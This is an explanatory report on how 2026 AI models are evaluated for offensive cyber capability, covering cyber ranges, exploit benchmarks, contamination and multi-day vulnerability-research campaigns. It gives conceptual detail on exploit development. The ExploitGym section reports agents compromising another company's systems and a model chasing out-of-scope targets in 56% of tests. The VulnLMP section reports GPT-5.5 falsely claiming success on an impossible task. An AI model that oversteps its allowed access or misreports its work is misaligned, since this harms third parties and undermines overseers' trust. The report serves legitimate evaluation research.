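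These ranges are smaller and simpler than real networks and, as AISI stresses, have no active defenders. A model is also not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It can spend hours on failed attempts before it finds the right machine and still get a perfect score on The Last Ones, but a security team might have disconnected it long before. When AISI judged that Sol could attack weakly defended networks, it meant ones with, for example, minimal monitoring and a slow response to intrusions.

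### Irregular's scenarios and single tasks

Irregular's CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attack scenarios in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from its own mistakes. The company's Atomic Challenges each have one objective. They cover vulnerability research and exploitation, evasion, and network attack simulation, which includes mapping a network and dealing with firewalls.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with Sol on both suites. Its figures for Sol differ from those in the company's earlier report on that model, so the table gives both.

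| Average success rate | GPT-5.5 | Sol, earlier report | Sol, Astra report | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | about 25% | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

The two sets of figures for Sol differ by four to six points on the Atomic Challenges, so a gap of that size between two models means little. Astra's 32-point gain on CyScenarioBench is far larger. Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, but still failed about four attempts in ten.

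Astra averaged 100% in two of the three Atomic domains, so scores there cannot rise further. In the third, evasion, there is plenty of room for improvement, but scores have barely changed from GPT-5.5 to Astra. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once, and the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks. Training may have made the models better at breaking into systems without making them better at avoiding detection, or the remaining evasion tasks may share some obstacle. Either way, a high score on a network without defenders does not indicate that the model could stay hidden on a defended one.

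Irregular also found that Sol did worse when a task required consistent reasoning over a long period or quick decisions under time pressure. Both abilities would matter in an attack on an actively defended network.

### A hardened network with no planted route

Unlike AISI's older ranges, its newest, Zero Energy, had no attack path planted by its designers. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists its protections, which include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that watches each computer for attacks. The model started without any login details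 and had to gain control of the Windows systems in the research division. AISI gave it no other guidance.

AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 of 11 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in 12 of 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An infrastructure fault cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the range in any of its runs.

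The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. This behaviour makes Zero Energy much stronger evidence than The Last Ones, where a model could succeed by finding planted weaknesses.

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI also switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well inside the simulation, and tested the models without their cyber safeguards. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. The protective software ran automatically, but no security team was watching or responding.

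Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that the result does not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also did not consider it evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he pointed out that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Help Net Security reports that he considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. This seems a fair reading, since the simulation was artificially easy in some ways, but Zero Energy lacked the old, unpatched systems that many companies have.

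AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models starting both inside and outside the network. That should show how much the router mistake helped.

### Why the strongest models now look alike

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives saturation as the reason for retiring both the CTF set and CVE-Bench, so it has no Astra scores on either. The replacement CTF set had been in use for only one generation of OpenAI's flagship models. The card's outside cyber results come from Irregular and do not include AISI's expert tasks or older ranges.

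When models solve nearly every challenge, a large difference in reliability produces only a small difference in score. On 63 challenges, a model with a true success rate of 97% would fail about two, and one with a rate of 99% would usually fail one or none. The weaker model fails three times as often, but a single run could easily give both the same score. An evaluator would need roughly 760 independent challenges for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

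More challenges of the same difficulty would still not show how hard a problem the models can solve. Sol scored at least 95% on both OpenAI's new challenges and AISI's expert tasks, which left little room for a better model to score higher. Those tests had no tasks hard enough to reveal a gap like the one on Zero Energy, where Astra always succeeded and Sol never did.

A saturated score shows that a model has the skills the test requires, at least under the test's conditions. After 2026, it would be hard to argue that the best models cannot reverse-engineer a small program or exploit a simple flaw in a website. But constructed targets may leave out the difficult part of the work. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw. When Booz Allen gave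 nine frontier models a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, all of them scored zero. This shows that success on a planted flaw is a poor guide to success on a genuine one. One flaw is too few to show that such models cannot find real vulnerabilities, and Irregular has reported that both Sol and Astra found real zero-days.

Models that succeed equally often can still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have a 100% success rate on Zero Energy, but a typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

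## Benchmarks that start from known vulnerabilities

Four benchmarks published in 2026 replace planted flaws with real ones that somebody has already found and fixed. The model gets an old, vulnerable version of a browser engine, an operating-system kernel or another widely used program, along with some information about the flaw. It then has to do part of the work needed to turn the flaw into an attack. Because the flaw is known, evaluators can check the result automatically and compare many models on the same tasks. But the model can skip most of the search, so these benchmarks provide little evidence of whether it could have found the flaw itself.

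### What the model gets and what it must produce

ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, measures how far a model gets with each of 41 V8 bugs. ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, counts only exploits that run the attacker's code. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires only an input that triggers the bug. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces KEX-bench, which tests the stage between triggering a bug and running code by requiring exploit primitives in the Linux and Windows kernels.

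| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model gets | What it must produce | How evaluators verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 V8 bugs | Source code, a short description and the fix | As many as possible of 16 capabilities, up to running its own code | Automatic checks built into the engine |
| ExploitGym | 898: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8, 193 from the Linux kernel | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the bug | An exploit that runs code and retrieves a secret string | The correct string, plus a judge model |
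| KEX-bench | 45: 25 Linux, 20 Windows | A description, the fix and, in one of two settings, a proof of concept | One named primitive | Inspection of the kernel from outside |
| SEC-bench Pro | 344: 103 from V8, 104 from Firefox's JavaScript engine, 137 from the Linux kernel | Source code, the parts to examine, the type of flaw and the expected error | A proof of concept | Runs on three versions of the program, plus a judge model |

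In ExploitBench, the model can read the fix, and some fixes come with a test that triggers the bug. This puts the model in the position of an attacker who builds an n-day exploit from a newly published update. In ExploitGym, the model doesn't get the fix by default, but it does get a working trigger, as it might from a public bug report.

SEC-bench Pro is the closest of the four to bug-finding. The model is told, for example, that certain source files contain a flaw in which the program uses memory it has already released. It isn't told where the flaw is, and must trigger it within 90 minutes without fuzzing (automatically feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs). A researcher who examines a current browser, however, has no guarantee that the files they choose contain a flaw.

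### How a grader knows that an exploit works

A model may mistake a failed exploit for a working one, or may pass the checker without exploiting anything. ExploitBench therefore requires the exploit to demonstrate each capability on a target that the model cannot predict.

The benchmark calls its 16 capabilities flags, here meaning items on a checklist rather than the hidden strings of a CTF challenge. They form five tiers:

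- two flags for reaching the faulty code
- three for triggering the bug
- four for primitives inside V8's own sandbox
- five for abilities outside that sandbox, such as reading any of the program's memory
- two for control, which means redirecting the processor and running the attacker's own code.

To test a model's claim that it can read any memory, the grader stores a random 64-bit number somewhere outside the sandbox, gives the exploit the location and checks whether the exploit returns the same number. For code execution, the grader picks a random name, and the exploit has to rename the engine's main thread to it. JavaScript has no command for this, so success means that the attacker's own instructions ran.

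The grader runs each check three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if the exploit passes all three. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit.

Even the highest flag is one stage short of a full exploit chain. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an account of the benchmarks from Anthropic, compares reaching it to taking control of an entire browser tab while the sandbox around the tab's process is still in place.

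Capturing ExploitGym's secret string proves that a model ran code with rights it should not have had, but not which flaw it used. Mythos Preview captured 226 strings, 69 of them through a flaw other than the assigned one. GPT-5.5 captured 210, 90 of them through a different flaw. In most of these cases, the model noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. In a few, it decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched the program for another.

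Wang and colleagues count only exploits of the assigned flaw as successes, which leaves 157 for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5. This makes the comparison fairer, because old software may contain easier flaws that a model already knows about. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, though, and when exploits of any flaw count, the two models captured almost the same number of strings.

A judge model identifies which flaw an exploit used. To test the judges, two experts labelled 58 runs by hand. GPT-5.5 matched the experts' labels on all 58 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched them on 56. In both of its errors, Opus 4.6 counted as a success an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw. Opus 4.6 was the only judge of Mythos Preview's runs, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

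Most ExploitGym tasks have no known solution, and some may be impossible, which can lead a model to look for a way around the task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued those targets in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

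A crash alone is not enough to verify a solution in SEC-bench Pro, because it may come from a bug other than the intended one. If the benchmark counted any crash, GPT-5.5 would have solved 58 of the V8 tasks, but only 49 of those crashes came from the intended bug.

A stricter rule requires the crash to disappear once the fix is in place, but it rejects many correct answers, such as when the fixed program still crashes on a related bug. On the Linux tasks, this rule would have given GPT-5.5 a score of 52 instead of 106. Lee and colleagues instead run each input on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions, and have a judge model assess the results. Based on their manual review, 99.1% of the successes the judge credited were correct, and it credited 97.2% of the true successes.

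### Many triggers, fewer primitives

GPT-5.5 solved 201 of 344 tasks (58.4%) on SEC-bench Pro, where the model only has to trigger the vulnerability, not exploit it. It did much better on the Linux kernel (77.4%) than on V8 (47.6%) or Firefox's engine (44.2%). A program reaches a kernel bug through a documented set of system calls, so the model has to find the right calls and the right order. In a browser engine, the model has to write JavaScript that puts the engine's compiler into a particular internal state, which the model can influence only indirectly.

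Claude Opus 4.6 solved 31% of the tasks and often ran out of time. On V8 it finished only 36 of 103 tasks within the 90-minute limit, and its success rate on those was 61%, higher than GPT-5.5's. The tasks it finished were probably easier than the rest, so it would not necessarily have solved 61% of all 103 with more time.

KEX-bench measures how often a model that triggers a kernel bug can also build the required exploit primitive. Without a proof of concept, Opus 4.6 triggered a confirmed kernel fault on 21 of the 25 Linux tasks and built the primitive on 14, while GPT-5.4 triggered faults on 17 and built the primitive on 5. With a proof of concept, Opus 4.6 built the primitive on 23 tasks and GPT-5.4 on 12. Part of the difficulty was therefore triggering the bug in the right way, but GPT-5.4 still failed on 13 tasks when it had a working trigger.

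Without a proof of concept, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each solved only 1 of the 20 Windows tasks. With one, Opus 4.6 solved 8 and GPT-5.4 solved 7. Jang and colleagues warn against concluding that Windows is harder to attack, because the Windows tasks required a different primitive, used different tools and came without the kernel's source code. The harness also made a large difference. With a proof of concept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of the 25 Linux tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but only 10 in OpenCode, another coding tool.

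ExploitBench covers the whole sequence on one target, V8. For each tier, the table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached at least one flag. The last column counts only the flag for code execution. The results come from the basic set-up, with V8's sandbox switched on.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Primitive inside the sandbox | Ability outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
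|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker models could sometimes trigger a bug but could rarely make use of it. The stronger public models built primitives inside the sandbox but got no further. GPT-5.5 came closest to getting past that point. On one bug, it reached every flag except code execution in the basic set-up, and it fully exploited the same bug with OpenAI's own command-line tool.

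Lee and Brumley describe Mythos Preview as having no such barrier, but their own counts suggest that it had a lower one. It failed to escape the sandbox on 14 of the 35 bugs where it had a primitive inside. When it did escape, it nearly always went on to run its own code.

Lee and Brumley doubt that the public models failed for lack of time, because the failed runs ended at widely varying points instead of clustering at the 300-turn limit. Their coaching experiment supports this view. Prompts to continue helped GPT-5.5 build primitives on more bugs, but it escaped the sandbox on only one.

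Wang and colleagues extended ExploitGym's time limit from two hours to six for two models. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview, the strongest model, was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. A time limit therefore understates a strong model's ability more than a weak one's.

The type of bug also affected results, mainly for the weaker models. Public models did best on bugs in WebAssembly, a compact format for running compiled code in browsers, where the relevant code is small and self-contained. They did worst on bugs in V8's optimising compilers, which require reasoning about several stages of compilation and their timing. Mythos Preview used bugs of both types to run code. A run in the basic set-up cost $204 on average with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5.

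It is unclear how independent the Claude results are. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for using its models but had no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude trials and gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified them. The automatic checks make errors unlikely in both cases.

On ExploitGym, where only code execution counts as success, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. Mythos Preview solved more tasks than GPT-5.5 on ordinary programs (107 to 71) and V8 (38 to 27), but fewer on the kernel (12 to 22). Mythos Preview also received an additional file of instructions, so prompting may explain part of its overall lead.

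### What protections change

The 157 and 120 successes came with standard protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated those tasks with protections on, the number of successes fell for V8 and for the other two groups of software. In ordinary programs, the protections included a secret value on the stack that reveals when an attacker has overwritten stack memory.

| Tasks solved, protections off → on | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
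|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |

Protections appear to have stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's, but these figures probably overstate the effect. Each model attempted each task once, and some of its successes would not have recurred even with the protections still off. On the ExploitBench bugs where Mythos Preview achieved code execution, it typically did so in two runs out of three. At that rate, repeating its 157 successful tasks with protections off would produce about 105 successes, so the fair comparison would be between 105 and the 45 it achieved with protections on. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the tasks with protections off, so nobody can say exactly how much of the drop was due to the protections.

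A smaller error in the other direction is that models did not get a second attempt at tasks they failed with protections off, though they might have solved a few of them with better luck.

Mythos Preview's results on V8 also differ greatly between the two benchmarks. With the V8 sandbox on, it ran code by exploiting 18 of 41 bugs in ExploitBench (44%) and 17 of 185 in ExploitGym (9%). In ExploitBench, it had three runs and access to the fix, and the bugs came from a public list of V8 exploits. In ExploitGym, it had one attempt of up to two hours and no access to the fix, and an automated tool had found many of the bugs, some of which may not be exploitable. A statement that a model "can exploit 44% of V8 bugs" is meaningless without these conditions.

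### What a pooled score counts

ExploitBench's headline results pool three runs, so a model gets credit for a flag on a given bug if it reached that flag in any of the three. By the pass@k formula, a model with a 30% chance of running its own code in each run would have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of succeeding at least once in three independent runs and an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) in five. Lee and Brumley had five runs for each Claude model but only three for each of the others, so they counted only three runs per Claude model to keep the scores comparable.

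Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 bugs, compared with 18 in Lee and Brumley's table. Cheng and colleagues counted six runs instead of three because they combined the basic set-up with the coached one.

A pooled score of 100% would mean that the model reached every flag on every bug at least once, but it could still have failed in most runs. If a model reached all 16 flags on a bug in one run and 8 in each of the other two, its pooled score for that bug would be 16, while its average would be 10.7. The ExploitBench website also publishes the average number of flags per run, which is a better guide to reliability.

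KEX-bench shows the difference between averaging runs and pooling them. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on every task, with a proof of concept. On Linux, it solved an average of 40.8% of the tasks per run, or about 10 of 25, but solved 21 at least once. On Windows, it averaged 24%, or about 5 of 20, and solved only 7 at least once. Pooling roughly doubled the Linux score because the model solved different tasks in different runs, while on Windows it mostly solved the same ones again.

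With these averages, the pass@k formula predicts pooled scores of 93% on Linux and 75% on Windows, but the actual scores were 84% and 35%.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scores

A model can score high on a benchmark that gives partial credit without ever achieving code execution. Nine of ExploitBench's 16 flags belong to the tiers up to and including primitives inside the sandbox. A model that captured only those nine on every bug would score 56%, and one that captured every flag except code execution would score 94%.

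All-or-nothing scoring hides partial progress here, as it does in CTF challenges. When only code execution counts, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both score zero on ExploitBench, although Opus 4.7 built exploit primitives on 12 bugs and Haiku 4.5 on none. A skilled person could do much more with Opus 4.7's results than with Haiku 4.5's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in ExploitGym, which gives no credit to a model that can read and write memory at will but cannot run code.

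OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave ExploitBench scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Astra, both without their usual safeguards. Sol's score doesn't correspond to a whole number of ExploitBench's 41 bugs, so it is probably a share of flags or an average over runs. If it is a pooled share of flags, and every bug can yield all 16, Sol averaged 12.6 flags per bug. To reach that average, it must have escaped the V8 sandbox on at least 21 bugs. GPT-5.5 had done so on two.

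The same 78.5% doesn't show how often Sol ran its own code. It could have done so on most of the bugs or, in principle, on none. A perfect score, however, requires code execution on every bug, in at least one run if OpenAI pooled several, and in every run if it reported an average. By this score, ExploitBench is now saturated.

ExploitGym gives no partial credit, and its scores were much lower. OpenAI reported 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.4%. All three scores are higher than GPT-5.5's 13.4% in the original study, but the increase is only a rough measure of progress. OpenAI has used different time limits for this benchmark, and a revised task set would change the percentages even if the models had not improved. For the same reason, converting the new percentages into numbers of tasks out of 898 could be misleading.

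SEC-bench Pro has the same problem. OpenAI reported 79.1% for Sol and 85.4% for Astra. The benchmark originally covered only the two browser engines and later added the Linux kernel. GPT-5.5 solved 58.4% of the full set but only 45.9% of the browser tasks, so a change of version alone could move a score by more than 12 points. The small gap between Sol and Astra also fits the benchmark's focus on triggering bugs, which both models do well. Astra's larger advantage is in what it does after triggering a bug.

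### Contamination and the 20 newer bugs

A test is contaminated if its answers were in the model's training data. All four benchmarks could be contaminated because they use publicly known bugs. The training data may include the original report, the fix, a researcher's explanation of how to exploit the bug, or a complete exploit.

Random targets prevent a model from copying an old exploit unchanged. An exploit copied from the internet often contains addresses that were correct on another machine, and both ExploitBench and KEX-bench would reject it. ExploitGym's judge also checks for reproductions of known public exploits. A model could still remember the idea behind an exploit and rebuild it with new addresses, which would require some skill but much less than inventing it.

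In the ExploitBench transcripts, Lee and Brumley mostly saw models apply general techniques for a type of bug, as a human researcher would, instead of reproducing a known exploit, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to use bugs that became public after the model's training data was collected. OpenAI was concerned that contamination might explain Astra's perfect score, so it built an internal version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this set and Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI describes these results as rates of code execution. They must be averages over repeated attempts, since 5.5% of 20 bugs would be 1.1 bugs.

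Astra's scores of 100% and 39% may measure different things, so the drop is not necessarily due to contamination. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on each new bug, independently in each run, counting a bug as solved when any of three runs succeeded would raise its score to 77%. Sol's drop from 78.5% to 5.5% may come largely from a scoring change that replaced partial credit with credit only for code execution.

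The new bugs may also be harder. Wang and colleagues found that models escaped the V8 sandbox with published techniques, and V8's developers may have blocked some of these by the summer of 2026. That could be why Astra used two previously unknown flaws in an exploit chain during the test. Contamination probably accounts for some of the rest, but OpenAI's results do not show how much. To measure its effect, an evaluator would have to score the old and new bugs by the same rule and match them for difficulty.

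The comparison between the two models is more informative. On the same new bugs, Astra's rate was about seven times Sol's. On the older set, Astra's score was only 1.3 times as high, partly because it could not exceed 100%. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the gap on the new bugs, because they are so recent. However, the set is small, so a few bugs that happened to suit Astra would change the ratio a lot.

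Cheng and colleagues used the same approach for smart contracts, which are programs that manage money on blockchains. They selected 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after the training data of every tested model ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, within eight attempts at each. Its success cannot come from training data about those attacks, though smart contracts are a very different target from a browser.

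Recent bugs are scarce, and a set of them does not stay uncontaminated for long. Only three of the 40 vulnerabilities in KEX-bench became public after the models' training data ended, too few for Jang and colleagues to calculate a meaningful success rate. OpenAI's 20 bugs will be unsuitable for testing any model trained on data from after the summer of 2026. Lee and colleagues designed SEC-bench Pro so that coding agents can turn newly disclosed bugs into tasks, which would allow evaluators to replace old tasks regularly. Scores would then need a date and a version number, because the tasks would change.

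## Multi-day campaigns that found bugs but no full exploit

In a hardened-target campaign, a model spends days searching a real, well-protected program for flaws, without knowing whether any exploitable ones exist. OpenAI's VulnLMP works this way, and OpenAI relied on it to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold. The table compares such a campaign with CTF challenges and benchmarks of known bugs.

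| | CTF challenge | Known-bug benchmark | Hardened-target campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a flaw guaranteed? | Yes, the designer planted it | Yes, though some bugs may be impossible to exploit | No |
| Is its place hinted? | Partly, since there are few places to look | Yes, by a description and sometimes the fix or a working trigger | No, the model has to choose where to look |
| Code size | A small program or website | A whole engine or kernel, which the hints narrow down | A whole product, with millions of lines in a browser |
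| Protections | Those the designer included | Some on and some off, depending on the benchmark | Those of the standard configuration |
| Duration | Minutes to hours | 90 minutes to six hours, where there is a time limit | Days |
| Feedback | The correct flag confirms success at once | Crashes, debugging tools and automatic checks | Crashes, debugging tools and a verifier that checks claims |
| Proof of success | The hidden string | A secret or random value, or a trigger that matches the known bug | Reproducible evidence that the verifier controls |

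A model that fails a CTF challenge has certainly missed something, because the challenge is guaranteed to contain a flaw. Failure in a campaign is harder to interpret because the model may not have missed anything.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes one known-bug benchmark, ExploitBench, as harder than another, ExploitGym, because ExploitBench leaves more protections on, including the V8 sandbox.

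The same post describes an internal OpenAI test that is closer to a campaign. The model searches a code repository that contains at least one known vulnerability, and earns points for severe findings (known or new), a working proof of concept and a good report. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a related model for security work, scored lower than Sol, which OpenAI believes is because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. The score depends partly on writing, whereas in VulnLMP the strongest evidence has to come from the verifier.

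### How VulnLMP works

OpenAI describes VulnLMP as its most open-ended internal test of cyber risk. The company has published only an outline of the procedure, so the examples here are invented.

The model begins with a target whose source code it can read, compile and run. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) names two of the targets, Chromium and Firefox. The model must first choose an attack surface, a part of the program that handles data from outside. In a browser, this could be the code that draws fonts, plays video or passes messages between processes. If the model picks code that attackers can't reach, it may find many bugs but none it can exploit.

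The harness keeps many lines of investigation going in parallel. One might involve looking for missing length checks in the font code, and another feeding unusual files to the video player. OpenAI ran the campaigns with high test-time compute, meaning the model used a lot of computing power while working on the task. The extra computing power lets the model read more code, follow more leads and return to abandoned ones.

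General-purpose testing tools often find little in a particular program, so VulnLMP also tests whether the model can build tools suited to that program. For example, if the model changes a font file at random, the browser will reject most of the results before running the code worth testing. The model could instead write a generator that produces valid font files with extreme contents.

When the program fails, the model tries to reproduce the failure, cuts the input down to the part that triggers it, works out the cause and tries to build an exploit primitive. At each step, it should also drop unpromising candidates. Known-bug benchmarks hardly test this ability, because someone has already confirmed that each bug is real.

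A verifier then checks the model's claims. If the model reports that its web page can read off-limits memory, the verifier could open the page in its own copy of the browser and check the claim with a random number, as ExploitBench's grader does. OpenAI calls such evidence "verifier-owned" and describes the checks as staged, which presumably means the verifier confirms a crash, a primitive and a full exploit separately.

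Models sometimes falsely claim success. In its system card for GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave models an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who relied on a model's own account of a campaign could count exploits that do not exist.

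### Why crashes count only as leads

OpenAI treats crashes, abnormal exits and sanitizer findings as leads. A sanitizer is a checking tool that developers build into a test version of a program. It stops the program as soon as the program accesses memory it should not, even if the error would have no visible effect in the released version. Sanitizers are very good at exposing hidden errors, but their reports do not show whether an attacker could exploit those errors.

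Some leads are false for reasons unrelated to the target's defences. To test the font code quickly, a model may write a small program that calls it directly with a combination of values the browser would never use. Any crash is then caused by the test program. Other crashes come from diagnostic code that developers leave out of the released product. A single flaw can also crash a program in hundreds of slightly different ways, so the number of crashes is a poor measure of how many flaws a model has found.

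For stronger evidence, OpenAI requires reproducible results, controls, and proof of either a security impact or a controlled primitive. A control is a comparison run without the supposed cause. If a page seems to change a protected value, the verifier can open a copy of the page without the step that triggers the bug. If the value still changes, the bug was not responsible.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol achieved

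GPT-5.6 Sol kept up research campaigns for several days. It produced real proof-of-concept inputs, reduced and reproduced crashes, and wrote root-cause analyses. In the strongest runs, it found credible memory-safety leads in hardened targets and turned some of them into controlled primitives. OpenAI lists three types of primitive:

- disclosure, which lets an attacker read memory that should be off limits
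- mutation, which lets an attacker change it
- control-flow corruption, which lets an attacker interfere with the order in which the program executes its instructions.

Control-flow corruption is the closest of these to running the attacker's own code. OpenAI does not say how many primitives Sol built or in which targets, so it is unclear whether Sol was typically one step or several steps away from a full chain.

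The older GPT-5.5 had tried to exploit a memory-safety flaw but got no further than an availability crash, which only lets an attacker stop the program. Sol built a controlled primitive from the same flaw. OpenAI gives this as an example of Sol telling promising leads from dead ends more efficiently.

This example shows that a model's failure to exploit a bug is poor evidence that the bug is harmless. A maintainer who had given the bug a low priority because GPT-5.5 failed to exploit it would have made a mistake. But OpenAI chose the example, and a single case cannot show how often Sol would do better than GPT-5.5, or whether GPT-5.5 would have succeeded with more attempts.

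Sol did not independently build a full exploit chain or achieve any other outcome that the verifier confirmed as Critical-level. OpenAI took the campaigns as evidence that Sol had High but not Critical capability.

### The same verdict on GPT-5.5 and the August models

OpenAI had also run VulnLMP on GPT-5.5, and described the results in almost the same words in April 2026. GPT-5.5 sustained campaigns for several days, built the same three types of primitive and produced no full chain. The only differences OpenAI reports are that Sol used fewer tokens to sort leads from dead ends and got further with the one flaw.

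ExploitBench suggests a much wider gap. If OpenAI pooled the flags from five runs, as it did in July, Sol's score implies that it escaped the V8 sandbox on at least ten times as many bugs as GPT-5.5. The original study of GPT-5.5 pooled only three runs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. VulnLMP mainly measures whether a model builds a full chain, so two models that both fall short get the same result even if one comes much closer.

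GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's own simulated networks, where a pass meant at least one success in 16 attempts. OpenAI still placed it below Critical, citing its limited ability to find and exploit novel vulnerabilities. OpenAI used this as evidence about the second clause of the Critical definition, which concerns new attack strategies, but as with Sol, the evidence is only indirect.

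On 6 August 2026, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. The accompanying document lists VulnLMP as OpenAI's test for Critical but reports no result from it. OpenAI placed the updated models below Critical because their measured capabilities were similar to those of the July versions.

The cyber results it published for the update come from CTF challenges, CVE-Bench and simulated networks. The updated Sol scored 97.06% on the CTF challenges, but the July version had already scored 96.7%, which left almost no room for improvement. The updated model also passed 10 of 12 simulated network scenarios. Neither result shows whether it had become better at vulnerability research on hardened software.

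OpenAI adds that it did no new training aimed at cyber capabilities between the near-final versions it tested and the versions it released. That statement does not cover changes made between the July and August models. A large jump in cyber capabilities within a month would have been surprising, but these tests could easily have missed one.

### Choosing the wrong lead and dropping the right one

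OpenAI concluded that both GPT-5.5 and Sol were limited mainly by their judgement in developing exploits, not by breadth of search. The models had enough leads but struggled to decide which ones deserved a lot of effort, turn crashes into exploit primitives, and rule out bugs that could only crash the program or mattered only for diagnostics.

Suppose a campaign against a browser produces two leads. In the first, a sanitizer detects that the image code writes 16 bytes past the end of a buffer when it opens a damaged picture. The write comes from a debugging routine that exists only in the test version. The model spends three days trying to control what the write hits, because any website can display a picture and a stray write is a common starting point for an exploit primitive. An experienced researcher would first have opened the picture in the released browser and found within minutes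 that nothing happened.

In the second lead, the tab crashes when a page removes a video that is still loading. The browser has released and cleared the memory that held a pointer, and it crashes when it follows the now-empty pointer. If the page could get its own data into that memory before the browser used it again, the attacker would control where the pointer led. The model dropped the lead because a crash from an empty pointer is normally useless to an attacker. It did so without checking why the pointer was empty, and so discarded the one exploitable bug in the campaign.

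Good judgement matters so much because most leads are worthless. Suppose a campaign produces 200 separate crashes, and a skilled attacker could exploit the bugs behind four of them. The model flags three of those four as promising, but also flags one in ten of the worthless crashes, so it pursues about 23 leads. If each takes two days, the model spends about 39 days on dead ends.

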